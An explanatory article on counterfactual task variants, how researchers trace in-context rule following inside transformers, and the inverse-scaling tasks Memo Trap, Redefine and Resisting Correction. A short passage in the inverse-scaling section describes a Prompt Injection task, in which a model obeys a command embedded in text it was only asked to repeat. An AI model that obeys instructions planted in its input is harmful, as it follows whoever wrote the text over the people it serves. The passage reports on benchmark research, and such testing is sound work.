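# Counterfactual task variants as tests of whether language models can set aside learned rules

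## How a language model uses its prompt, and how researchers trace it

A counterfactual task variant is a familiar task with one rule changed, such as adding in base 8 instead of base 10, using 462 as the value of π, or ending a proverb with a different word. Researchers use these variants to test whether a language model can follow its prompt when the prompt contradicts its training. The results are hard to interpret without some idea of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, and of the experiments researchers use to trace that process inside the network.

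### Next-token prediction, priors and in-context learning

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. During training, developers run the model on a large amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. To write an answer, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a likely token and adds it to the text.

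Training causes a model to assign high probability to particular continuations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Obama" after "Barack", a pairing that a model can store without using anything else in the text. An answer's prior is the probability it gets from training, before the model takes account of any rule in the prompt. The prior for "6" after "3+3=" is very high.

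The prompt can shift these expectations. Given only the token "N", the older model GPT-2 predicts common endings such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and also describes testing a small model on a pop lyric that contains the words "I missed you so bad" twice. After the first "so", the model predicted "much", following its prior. After the second, it predicted "bad". A far larger model, given more of the song, predicted "bad" the first time because it had memorised the lyric. So we can't tell from a correct answer alone whether it came from training or from the prompt, and counterfactual variants distinguish the two.

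In-context learning means performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways of measuring it. One is to put a few worked examples, or shots, into the prompt and count correct answers on new cases. The other, which they used, is to measure how much better a model predicts late in a long text than early in it. They compared the loss (the penalty for giving the true token a low probability) at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Most work on altered rules counts correct answers instead, and the two measures depend on partly different mechanisms in the model.

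### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total at each text position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers have added.

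Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for each position and a key for that position and every earlier one. Where a query and key match well, the head "attends" to the key's position and copies information (the value) from there into the query's position. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

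Gemma-2 9B, a mid-sized model from Google, has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 heads in all. Every head adds its output to the same stream, so an experimenter can replace one head's contribution and leave the others' direct contributions in place. The tracing methods below all depend on this.

### The induction head

The best-understood in-context mechanism copies a repeated pattern. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again (A B ... A), two attention heads in different layers together predict B.

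1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one step back, to A. It adds to B's residual stream a mark that amounts to "the token before this one was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head, which sits in a later layer, computes a query for A. Its keys come from the residual stream, so the key at B now carries the mark from step 1. Query and key match, and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity into the stream at the second A, which raises the logit for B.

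In the GPT-2 example, A is "N" and B is "athan". One head could not do this alone, because how strongly a head attends from one position to another depends only on what the residual stream holds at those two positions. At B, the stream holds nothing about the preceding token until a head in an earlier layer adds that information, so single-layer models lack induction heads.

The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, and researchers use this fact to find the heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice. A head's induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence.

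Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In their models, these heads formed early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning by their measure jumped in the same window. Removing the heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They acknowledged that they had only correlations for large models. Later findings are mixed. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing the induction heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced performance on made-up token sequences to chance, while silencing as many random heads had little effect.

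In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested models on 19 few-shot language tasks after removing either induction heads or function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. They concluded that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy, while removing induction heads did more harm to the prediction of later tokens. These results therefore support the original proposal better for the measure that Olsson and colleagues chose than for the few-shot tasks that matter here.

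Even the three-step account is a simplification. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it in a two-layer model. On their scale, 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means it exactly matches the model's loss on every example. The minimal version scored 28%, and a version that allowed some extra routes through the first layer scored 49%.

Literal copying also cannot produce some altered answers. For the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the answer that fits the examples is 7, which does not appear in it. A head that copies the token after an earlier "=" would promote 3 or 5 instead.

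### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

To find the components behind that 7, an experimenter sets the prompt beside a twin:

- the standard prompt, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", which calls for 6;
- the altered prompt, "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", which calls for 7.

The two prompts differ only in two digits, so the information that makes a model favour 7 on one and 6 on the other must pass from those digits to the end of the prompt. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) used pairs like this to trace the altered rule.

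In ablation, the crudest method, the experimenter runs the model on the altered prompt, removes one head's contribution and checks whether the model still answers 7. The simplest way to remove the contribution is to set it to zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a head's usual output as a baseline. The researchers instead replaced the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which erases what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps what is constant.

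Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For the pair above, researchers run the model on the standard prompt and save its internal values. They then run it on the altered prompt, but replace the output of one head with the saved value. All later layers compute as usual, and the researchers measure how far the answer moves from 7 towards 6. They repeat this for each head. Because the saved value comes from a prompt that is also a list of sums in the same format, the patch preserves everything the two prompts have in common.

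A patch at one head still changes everything downstream of it. Suppose that patching an early head P moves the answer towards 6. P may act on the logits directly, or it may supply information to a later head Q that does. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised, separates these cases. The experimenter patches P and records what Q's input becomes when the change reaches Q without passing through other attention heads. The experimenter then reruns the altered prompt with only that input replaced. If the answer moves, the connection from P to Q matters. The same procedure measures P's direct effect on the answer when the logits take Q's place.

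### Reading a patching result

The usual yardstick is the logit difference. For this pair:

F = logit(6) − logit(7)

A positive F means the model favours the default answer, a negative F the altered one. F is also the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To compare patches, Ye and colleagues divide the change in F by the gap between the two unpatched prompts:

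r = (F after patching − F on the altered prompt) / (F on the altered prompt − F on the standard prompt)

An r of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an r of −100% means the patch made the model treat the altered prompt as if it were the standard one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Run | F | Odds between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | +5 | about 148 to 1 for 6 |
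| Altered prompt | −3 | about 20 to 1 for 7 |
| Altered prompt, one head patched | −1 | about 2.7 to 1 for 7 |

Here r = (−1 + 3) / (−3 − 5) = 2 / (−8) = −25%. The patched head carries a quarter of the difference between the prompts.

After this patch, 7 is still the more likely answer, so counting correct answers would not reveal the head's effect. Probabilities would, but patches of the same size in logits can change them by different amounts. If 6 and 7 were the only candidates, this patch would lower the probability of 7 from 95% to 73%, and a second patch of the same size in logits would lower it from 73% to 27%. The choice of metric can change a study's conclusions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP layers in a version of GPT-2 that was recalling facts, and the last token of the subject's name looked more important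 by probability than by logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference but warn that mere damage to the model can be mistaken for a real effect. With the invented numbers, a patch that damaged the model so badly that 6 and 7 got equal logits would give F = 0 and r = 3 / (−8) = −37.5%, a larger score than the real head's. Researchers can avoid this mistake by also looking at the two logits separately.

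An r of −25% is evidence that, on these prompts, the model needs this head to favour 7 as strongly as it does, but not that the head would be enough by itself. To test that, an experimenter patches in the other direction, copying the head's output from the altered run into the standard run to see whether 7 gains. The two tests can give different results. If 7 depends on two heads together, patching out either one gives −100%, but neither can produce 7 alone. If either head is enough, patching out one at a time gives 0 for both. The scores of separate heads therefore need not add up to 100%.

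Wang and colleagues found a real example of the second kind in GPT-2 small, which had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers removed the heads that normally copy the name to the output, other heads that had been idle took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head can look much less important than it is. Components that do the same job on both prompts are even harder to detect. The model must add 3 and 3 to answer 7, but it also does this addition on the standard prompt, so patching between the two runs will barely reveal the components responsible.

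The score r also doesn't show what a head computes. A score of −25% could come from a head that adds one, suppresses 6, or passes on another head's result. Wang and colleagues needed a separate experiment to determine what their name-copying heads compute. They fed names directly through the heads' weights and checked which tokens ranked highest. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

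## What a counterfactual task variant is and what failure on one shows

To trace an altered rule through a model, researchers first need a test on which the altered rule and the default rule give different answers. They also need to know what failure on that test shows, which is less obvious than it seems.

### A task as a function of an input and a world

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a "world" *w*:

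y = f_w(x)

The world is the set of usually unstated conditions that the answer depends on. For addition, these include the number base. In the default world (base 10), 27+35 is 62. In base 9 it is 63, because 7+5 is twelve, which is written as 13 in base 9. A counterfactual task variant changes the world *w* and keeps the task *f*. Replacing 27+35 with 28+35 changes only the input, and replacing it with 27×35 changes the task.

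Ordinary tests rely on new inputs, but a model trained on much of the web may have seen the test questions in training, so a right answer may be a remembered one. Changing the world, meaning the rules a task assumes, tests a different kind of generalisation. The altered world only has to be less common in the training text than the default. Wu and colleagues do not claim that it is absent, since people do write about base 9.

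Researchers choose the default world by guessing which one is most common in the training text, and they can guess wrong. In one task, models give the coordinates of objects in a room. The researchers took as the default a system in which *y* increases downwards, as in most image-processing libraries, and one variant swaps north and south. On that variant, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 71%, but that of PaLM-2, a Google model, rose from 84% to 95%. A possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that some plotting libraries have *y* increase upwards, so the altered system may have been the more common one in PaLM-2's training text.

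### The suite and its comprehension checks

Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks and tested early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on them. The tasks include addition, programming, logic, drawing, guitar chords and chess. The prompt describes each altered rule in words. For base 11, it contains an instruction to assume that all numbers are in base 11, followed by a list of the eleven digits and the addition problem.

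A model could fail such a question because it didn't understand the altered rule. The researchers therefore paired each variant with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on that rule. For addition, the model has to name the number that follows a given one. In base 9, 20 follows 18, but a model that ignores the base will answer 19. The programming variant uses an invented language, ThonPy, which is Python with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0. In one check, the model has to give the item at position 4 of "qrstu", which is "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. The chess variant swaps the knights and bishops, and the model has to name their starting squares.

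The table gives some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent. The task prompts included the phrase "Let's think step by step".

| Task | Altered rule | Default score | Altered score | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
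| Placing objects in a room | East and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Recalling notes of famous melodies | Keys other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

For addition, the researchers used only sums whose answer in the altered base differs from the base-10 answer. A model that ignored the base would score 0, so GPT-4's score of 38.6% shows that it applied the altered rule to some extent. It did better in bases 8 (60.2%), 11 (56.5%) and 16 (74.0%).

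These scores are old, and later work on similar variants has mostly used smaller open models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when questions came with rules contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models (models trained to write out long working before they answer) addition and multiplication problems in bases 10 and 7, with numbers of one to ten digits. With 32 attempts at each problem, every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average the models never solved 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so the change of base accounts for only part of that difference. None of these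 models is among the strongest of 2026, and the results don't show how large the gap is for those.

Test designers also use counterfactual variants to keep models from scoring well by memorising published tests. *MatheMagic* (2025), for example, generates school mathematics problems with altered rules, such as "+" meaning multiplication.

### Tests that are easy to confuse with it

A counterfactual task variant changes the procedure for getting from question to answer, whereas a false fact in a supplied document changes only the input. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a test of the second kind, in which models answer questions from tables whose values contradict the real world. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to read off one cell. On harder questions, which required combining tables or longer reasoning, its accuracy was 10 and then 19 percentage points lower than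 with true tables. The distinction is not sharp, because the logic task in Wu and colleagues' suite also rewrites the premises, and a model that reasons only from the premises given would need no new procedure for it.

A causal "what if" question also differs from a counterfactual task variant, because it leaves the rules of the world as they are. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as asking whether an outcome would have been different if someone had acted differently in the past. The hard part is working back from what happened to the circumstances behind it, and then forward again from the changed action, so a model can fail such questions without any learned rule interfering. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses short programs to separate these steps. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect at predicting the effect of a change when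 they did not have to work backwards, and scored less than half when they did. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two best of six models on the open-ended questions in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), were far from perfect.

The paired prompts used in activation patching serve a different purpose, and neither prompt has to break a rule. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing one name gives a usable pair, even though the same rule of English governs both versions. The prompts that begin "1+1=2" and "1+1=3" are both a pair for patching and a default task with its variant.

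### Stated and demonstrated rules

Wu and colleagues state the altered rule, while Ye and colleagues demonstrate it with "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", and the model has to work out the rule from these examples. A model may misread or ignore a stated rule, and the comprehension checks are meant to catch misreadings. A demonstrated rule may be ambiguous, so the model may infer a different rule from the one intended. The two examples above fit both "add the numbers and then add one" and "double the first number and add one". Both rules give 7 for 3+3, but for 3+4 the first gives 8 and the second gives 7.

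Many prompts both state the rule and give worked examples. In a follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues stated the base and then gave up to 16 worked sums, each with the carrying spelled out. A model can copy the method from these examples even if it understood little of the statement, so a good score doesn't show that the statement alone was enough.

### Three ways to abandon a rule

A model that gives up a learned rule might do any of three things:

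- suppress the default answer, by giving it a lower score than it would otherwise get;
- correct the default answer, by working it out and then adjusting it;
- recompute, by applying the altered rule from the start without ever forming the default answer.

When a prompt asks for a proverb with a different last word, suppressing the usual word is enough because almost any other will do. Arithmetic under a changed rule requires a specific answer, and lowering the score of 6 after "3+3=" does not favor 7 over 8.

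Correction and recomputation can both produce the right answer every time. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the sum 14+57 as a base-8 example. The default base-10 answer is 71, and the base-8 answer is 73.

A model that corrects a base-10 answer would first get 71. It would then detect that the units column, 4+7, is at least eight and so produces a carry in base 8. A carry removes eight from the column in base 8 but ten in base 10, so the units digit of 71 is 2 too low. Adding 2 gives 73.

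A model that recomputes would add 4 and 7 to get eleven, which is one eight and three. It would write 3, carry 1, and add 1, 5, and 1 in the next column to get 7, which again gives 73.

Another way to solve 14 + 57 in base 8 is to convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the sum back. In base 8, 14 stands for twelve and 57 for forty-seven. Their sum is fifty-nine, or seven eights and three, so the answer is 73. This method uses ordinary base-10 addition, but it still counts as recomputation because it never produces 71, the sum of 14 and 57 when they are read as base-10 numbers.

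The two methods agree for any pair of two-digit numbers, because adding 2 for every base-8 carry out of the right-hand column, and 20 for every carry out of the next, turns the default answer into the correct one. Even a perfect score on a thousand such sums would therefore not show which method the model used. Mistakes are more informative, because a model that tries to correct the default answer may leave 71 unchanged or adjust it by the wrong amount. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it computes 71 before reaching 73.

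### From a drop in accuracy to memorised procedures

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' success on the default tasks rested at least partly on procedures that work only under the default conditions. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The default task and the altered task are equally hard.
2. The model has understood the altered rule.
3. A model with a general procedure for the task would then do about equally well on both.
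4. The model does much worse on the altered task.
5. So some of its success on the default task comes from a procedure that does not carry over.

The drop itself is a measurement. Everything else in the argument is open to objection.

#### Unequal difficulty

Wu and colleagues concede that equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average than in base 10. The method a model uses matters more. Suppose it converts each of the two numbers to base 10, adds them and converts the result back, and gets each of these four steps right 90% of the time. It would score 90% on base-10 sums, which need only the addition, and about 66% on sums in other bases, a drop of 24 points with no difference in its ability to add.

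Melodies raise the same problem. A musician who knows a tune in C major may recall the note in that key and then shift it to the new one, so the altered task takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues answer that relying on this method may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. That seems right about recalling the tune, which the musician has stored in one key, but less convincing about shifting the note, which is a general skill if it works for any tune and any key.

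Difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, though. Base 16 has the most digits and so the largest table of single-digit sums to master, yet GPT-4 did better in it than in base 8, 9 or 11. Base 9 is barely harder than base 8, but GPT-4 scored 38.6% in base 9 and 60.2% in base 8. Closeness to base 10 doesn't explain the scores either, since 9 and 11 are the nearest bases and had the lowest scores. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these bases turn up more often in text, and the scores follow this familiarity much better than they follow difficulty.

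#### Misread rules

Some of the models may well have misread the task. GPT-3.5 answered 94.1% of the programming check questions correctly in ordinary Python but only 25.9% in ThonPy. Its drop from 54.0% to 10.6% on the main task may therefore show little more than that it kept treating ThonPy as Python.

GPT-4 usually passed the checks, but passing is weaker evidence when the check and the task are in separate prompts, because a model that correctly names the number after 18 in one prompt may still fall back on base 10 in the next. The room task avoids this weakness by requiring the model to state the altered directions in the same answer as the positions, so a correct statement followed by wrong positions shows that the model did not apply the rule it had just stated. With east and west swapped, GPT-4 stated the directions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only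 23% of rooms. With the directions turned by 180 degrees, it again stated them correctly every time but got only 9% of rooms right, below the roughly 17% expected from random placement.

Still, a large drop can come from an ambiguous prompt rather than a failure to set aside a learned rule. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun of a test that adds seemingly irrelevant details to mathematics problems, reproduced the original large drop in GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only when it included questions where the added detail might reasonably matter. The drop shrank drastically without those questions. That test doesn't alter a rule, and "use base 9" leaves less room for interpretation than a stray detail in a story. But a prompt that asks a model to accept premises contrary to common sense leaves more room, so a drop on such a variant means little until someone has checked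 each question for ambiguity.

#### Unequal practice

The most doubtful assumption is that a general procedure works equally well in every world. Someone who understands column addition can add in base 9, but they have used "7+5=12" thousands of times and "7+5=13" hardly ever, so they would make more mistakes in base 9 even though the procedure is the same.

A follow-up by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9 it rose more slowly, to 48.1% with one example and 88.4% with sixteen, while base-10 accuracy was 99.9%. The researchers stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But the gap in base 9 had shrunk from about 60 points to under 12 with no change to the model's weights, so an inability to carry out the altered procedure can't explain most of the original failure.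 In some bases, accuracy fell at first. A single example lowered it from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11 and from 74.0% to 49.1% in base 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

Reasoning models provide similar evidence. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tested small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on questions such as 6+3 in base 7. By default, the models mostly reasoned straight to an answer. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to trigger checking and backtracking, raised accuracy by up to 60%, although the word contains no information about base 7. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest of their models solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Each sum has several hundred possible answers, so blind guessing would rarely succeed. More attempts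 can therefore reveal an ability that a model uses unreliably, but on base-7 products of seven or more digits, the same model never succeeded in 32 attempts.

GPT-4's results on longer numbers give no particular support to the idea that it memorised sums in base 10. From two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues interpret the slower fall in base 10 as an effect of memory, since remembered answers don't get harder as the numbers grow. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model can hardly have memorised the answers to most of them. A constant error rate per column would also produce a steeper fall where errors are common. It would take base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to about 15%, almost exactly the measured figure. It would take base-10 accuracy from 98.2% only to about 96%, so the measured fall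 in base 10 was faster than a constant error rate predicts. This assumption is too simple for other bases as well (in base 8 it predicts 36%, and GPT-4 scored 24%).

A near-perfect score on two-digit sums is weak evidence of a fully reliable procedure, even in base 10. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on base-10 addition with numbers of up to 100 digits and instructed them to write only the answer. Most models already made errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except one that could run code. A near-perfect two-digit score also doesn't rule out a general procedure with occasional slips. A 1% chance of error per digit would still leave about 82% of 20-digit sums correct.

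#### Human performance

People would probably also do worse in base 9, at least at first, but that wouldn't show that they can't add. Wu and colleagues address this objection with the distinction linguists draw between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. They expect that people would do worse on counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary versions under a time limit, but equally well with time to think and revise. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't test people on the suite.

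If it's right, the fair comparison is with a model that has room to work through the problem. Step-by-step prompts gave some of that room, with mixed results. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9 but fell from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8. The worked examples and the forced opening word helped more. The human case also suggests that the title's choice between reasoning and reciting is too stark. An adult who adds 27 and 35 recalls that 7+5 is 12 and then applies a general method of carrying. Wu and colleagues say that the two can coexist, and note that models that do well on a default task usually do well on its variant too.

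#### What "memorised" means

If every premise holds, the drop in accuracy shows that some part of the model's default procedure does not carry over to the variant. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model recites stored answers. An ordinary pocket calculator can add numbers it has never been given before but cannot add in base 9, so it would fail the variant completely without having memorised any sums. "Memorised" could mean a stored answer, a stored table of single-digit sums inside a general method, or a whole method tied to base 10, and the drop in accuracy is compatible with all three.

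*Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that models don't store each answer separately. The researchers fine-tuned models on mathematics with altered rules, and the models then applied those rules to new kinds of problem. Models that also accept images applied the rules to problems shown as pictures, though their fine-tuning had included no pictures. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result doesn't show that a prompt can replace a rule as thoroughly.

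The size of a drop also doesn't show which wrong answers the model gave. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* counts a large enough drop as confirmation that models recite, though it also examines their written reasoning for signs of recitation. The chess task shows why a drop alone is not enough. Half of its openings are legal only with the usual setup and half only with the knights and bishops swapped, so a model that kept to the usual setup would get every answer on the variant wrong. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so it was not simply applying the usual setup. The equivalent check in arithmetic is to count how many wrong answers are exactly the base-10 sum, as researchers have since done for base 8.

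## Memo Trap, Redefine and other tasks on which larger models did worse

Wu and colleagues compared a model's scores under the default rule and an altered one. Other researchers have kept the altered task the same and compared models of different sizes. Larger models, and models trained for longer, do better on most tests. Researchers call the opposite pattern inverse scaling. Inverse scaling on a counterfactual variant suggests that something models gain from more training makes it harder for them to follow the altered rule.

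### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022, a group of researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Each entry included at least 300 prompts with correct answers, along with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with prompts that only GPT-3 handled badly. They measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which reflects both the model's size and the amount of text it has processed.

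The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second prizes and no $100,000 grand prize, largely because the entries didn't show convincingly that failure would matter in practice.

They also hired people to answer a sample of each task to check the labels, because wrong labels can produce inverse scaling. For example, if a test counts "False" as the right answer to true statements, better models will score lower. People agreed with the labels at least 98% of the time on every winning task, and every time on the three tasks discussed below.

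McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four proposed causes:

- Strong prior: the model repeats what it learned in training and disregards the prompt.
- Unwanted imitation: the model reproduces mistakes that are common in human writing, such as logical fallacies.
- Distractor task: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one. Asked what a beagle is not, it picks "dog".
- Misleading examples: the worked examples are correct but also fit a wrong rule. If every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, the model may judge the next bet by its outcome.

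The categories overlap. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model is told to continue "A, B, A, B, A," with an unexpected symbol, so the correct answer is another A. The organisers filed it under distractor tasks but compared it to the strong-prior tasks, because in both an instruction conflicts with a habit. Here the habit is the pattern copying that induction heads perform, so the wrong answer comes from the prompt and not from a memorised text. Google's PaLM models scored below 5% at every size.

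Four winners count as strong-prior tasks. One of them, Prompt Injection, asks the model to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, such as an order to list the seven dwarves. A model that fails obeys the command, so it follows the wrong instruction rather than falling back on a learned fact. The other three tasks are closer to counterfactual variants.

### Memo Trap, Redefine and Resisting Correction

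| Task | Items | Example | Altered answer | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 936 | Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy. | fonder. |
| Redefine | 1,244 | Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π? | 4 | 3 |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions. | prios | priors |

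Each Resisting Correction prompt tells the model to repeat the input and shows two sentences repeated correctly. One item then gives a sentence with a misspelling and the start of its repetition, up to "will follow". The model's next word determines whether it gets the item right. Other items change a word in a famous quotation or switch a singular to a plural.

Of the three tasks, only Redefine requires the model to work something out from the altered rule, and usually not much. Some items redefine ordinary words, and others change how to read an expression. One tells the model to view a number as text, without computing anything, and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The correct answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1, so only a model that can add is likely to make this mistake.

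The models don't write their answers. A program reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the two options and ignores all other continuations:

share of the altered answer = P(altered) / (P(altered) + P(default))

If an option has several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An item counts as correct when the correct option's share is above one half, and accuracy is the percentage of correct items. For single-token answers, this is the percentage of items with a negative logit difference F. Random guessing would score 50%.

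Comparing the probabilities of two given answers makes it easy to test models that can't follow instructions well enough to give a usable answer, but it also changes what the score means. If a model gives "heavy." a probability of 0.2% and "fonder." 0.1%, it passes the item with a share of 67%, though it would almost always write something else. A model can also pass any item just by making the default answer less likely. For the question about π, it can pass by lowering the probability of 3, whether or not it uses 462. But a score well below 50% is hard to get through ignorance, because a model must recognise the default answer to prefer it so consistently.

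Memo Trap may penalise a model that is following the instruction. A model told to end with "heavy" might favour "fonder" because it is starting a longer ending that obeys, such as "fonder when the bags are heavy". McKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a full stop to both options to rule this out, and the example they print already has one.

### The scaling curves

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell almost continuously with scale in most model families. GPT-4 scored below 50% and below every GPT-3 model. Results on Redefine were noisier, but in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the smallest models scored above 50%, while the largest models in more than half of the families scored 50% or lower. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the misspelled word, and larger ones failed more often. Accuracy rose again among the largest models in several families,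 but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) give exact percentage accuracies for four PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. B stands for billion parameters (model weights).

| Task | PaLM 1B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
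| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |

Google trained the smallest model on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. The large drop in performance from the 1B model to the 8B model on two of the tasks could therefore come from more parameters, more text or both.

On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in Anthropic and OpenAI models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in models without that training, which surprised the organisers. The training may have rewarded the behaviour that the task penalises, since people who give an assistant misspelled text usually want it corrected. The test may also have been unfair to the Anthropic models, because the organisers didn't put the prompts into the dialogue format used in those models' fine-tuning.

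### Why a larger model could do worse

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" occurs many times on the web, and larger models memorise more of their training text. They cite a measurement in which models memorised roughly 19% more of the training data with each tenfold increase in size. They think larger models rely more on this memorised text and therefore less on the prompt.

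The accuracy figures support only part of this. Let *a* be how strongly the model favours the default answer before it gets the instruction, measured in logits, and let *b* be how far the instruction moves it towards the altered answer. Then

F = a − b

and the model fails whenever *a* is larger than *b*. With invented numbers:

| Model | a | b | F | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | heavy. |
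| Large | 6 | 4 | +2 | fonder. |

Here the instruction affects the large model much more than the small one, but the large model fails because its prior has grown even more. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't show that larger models are less influenced by their prompts. To test whether they are, a researcher would have to score the same proverb with and without the instruction and compare *b* across model sizes.

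Small models may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with following instructions. In Resisting Correction, the prompt contains the words "will follow prios", and then "will follow" appears again. An induction head would copy "prios" here even if the model made no use of the instruction to repeat the sentence. A small model with working induction heads and a weak knowledge of spelling could do very well. In Memo Trap, the word "heavy" also appears in the prompt, but after different words, so literal copying is less likely to produce it. This fits PaLM 1B's scores of 92.6% on Resisting Correction and 54.6% on Memo Trap, but the contest measured only behaviour, so the role of induction heads is a guess.

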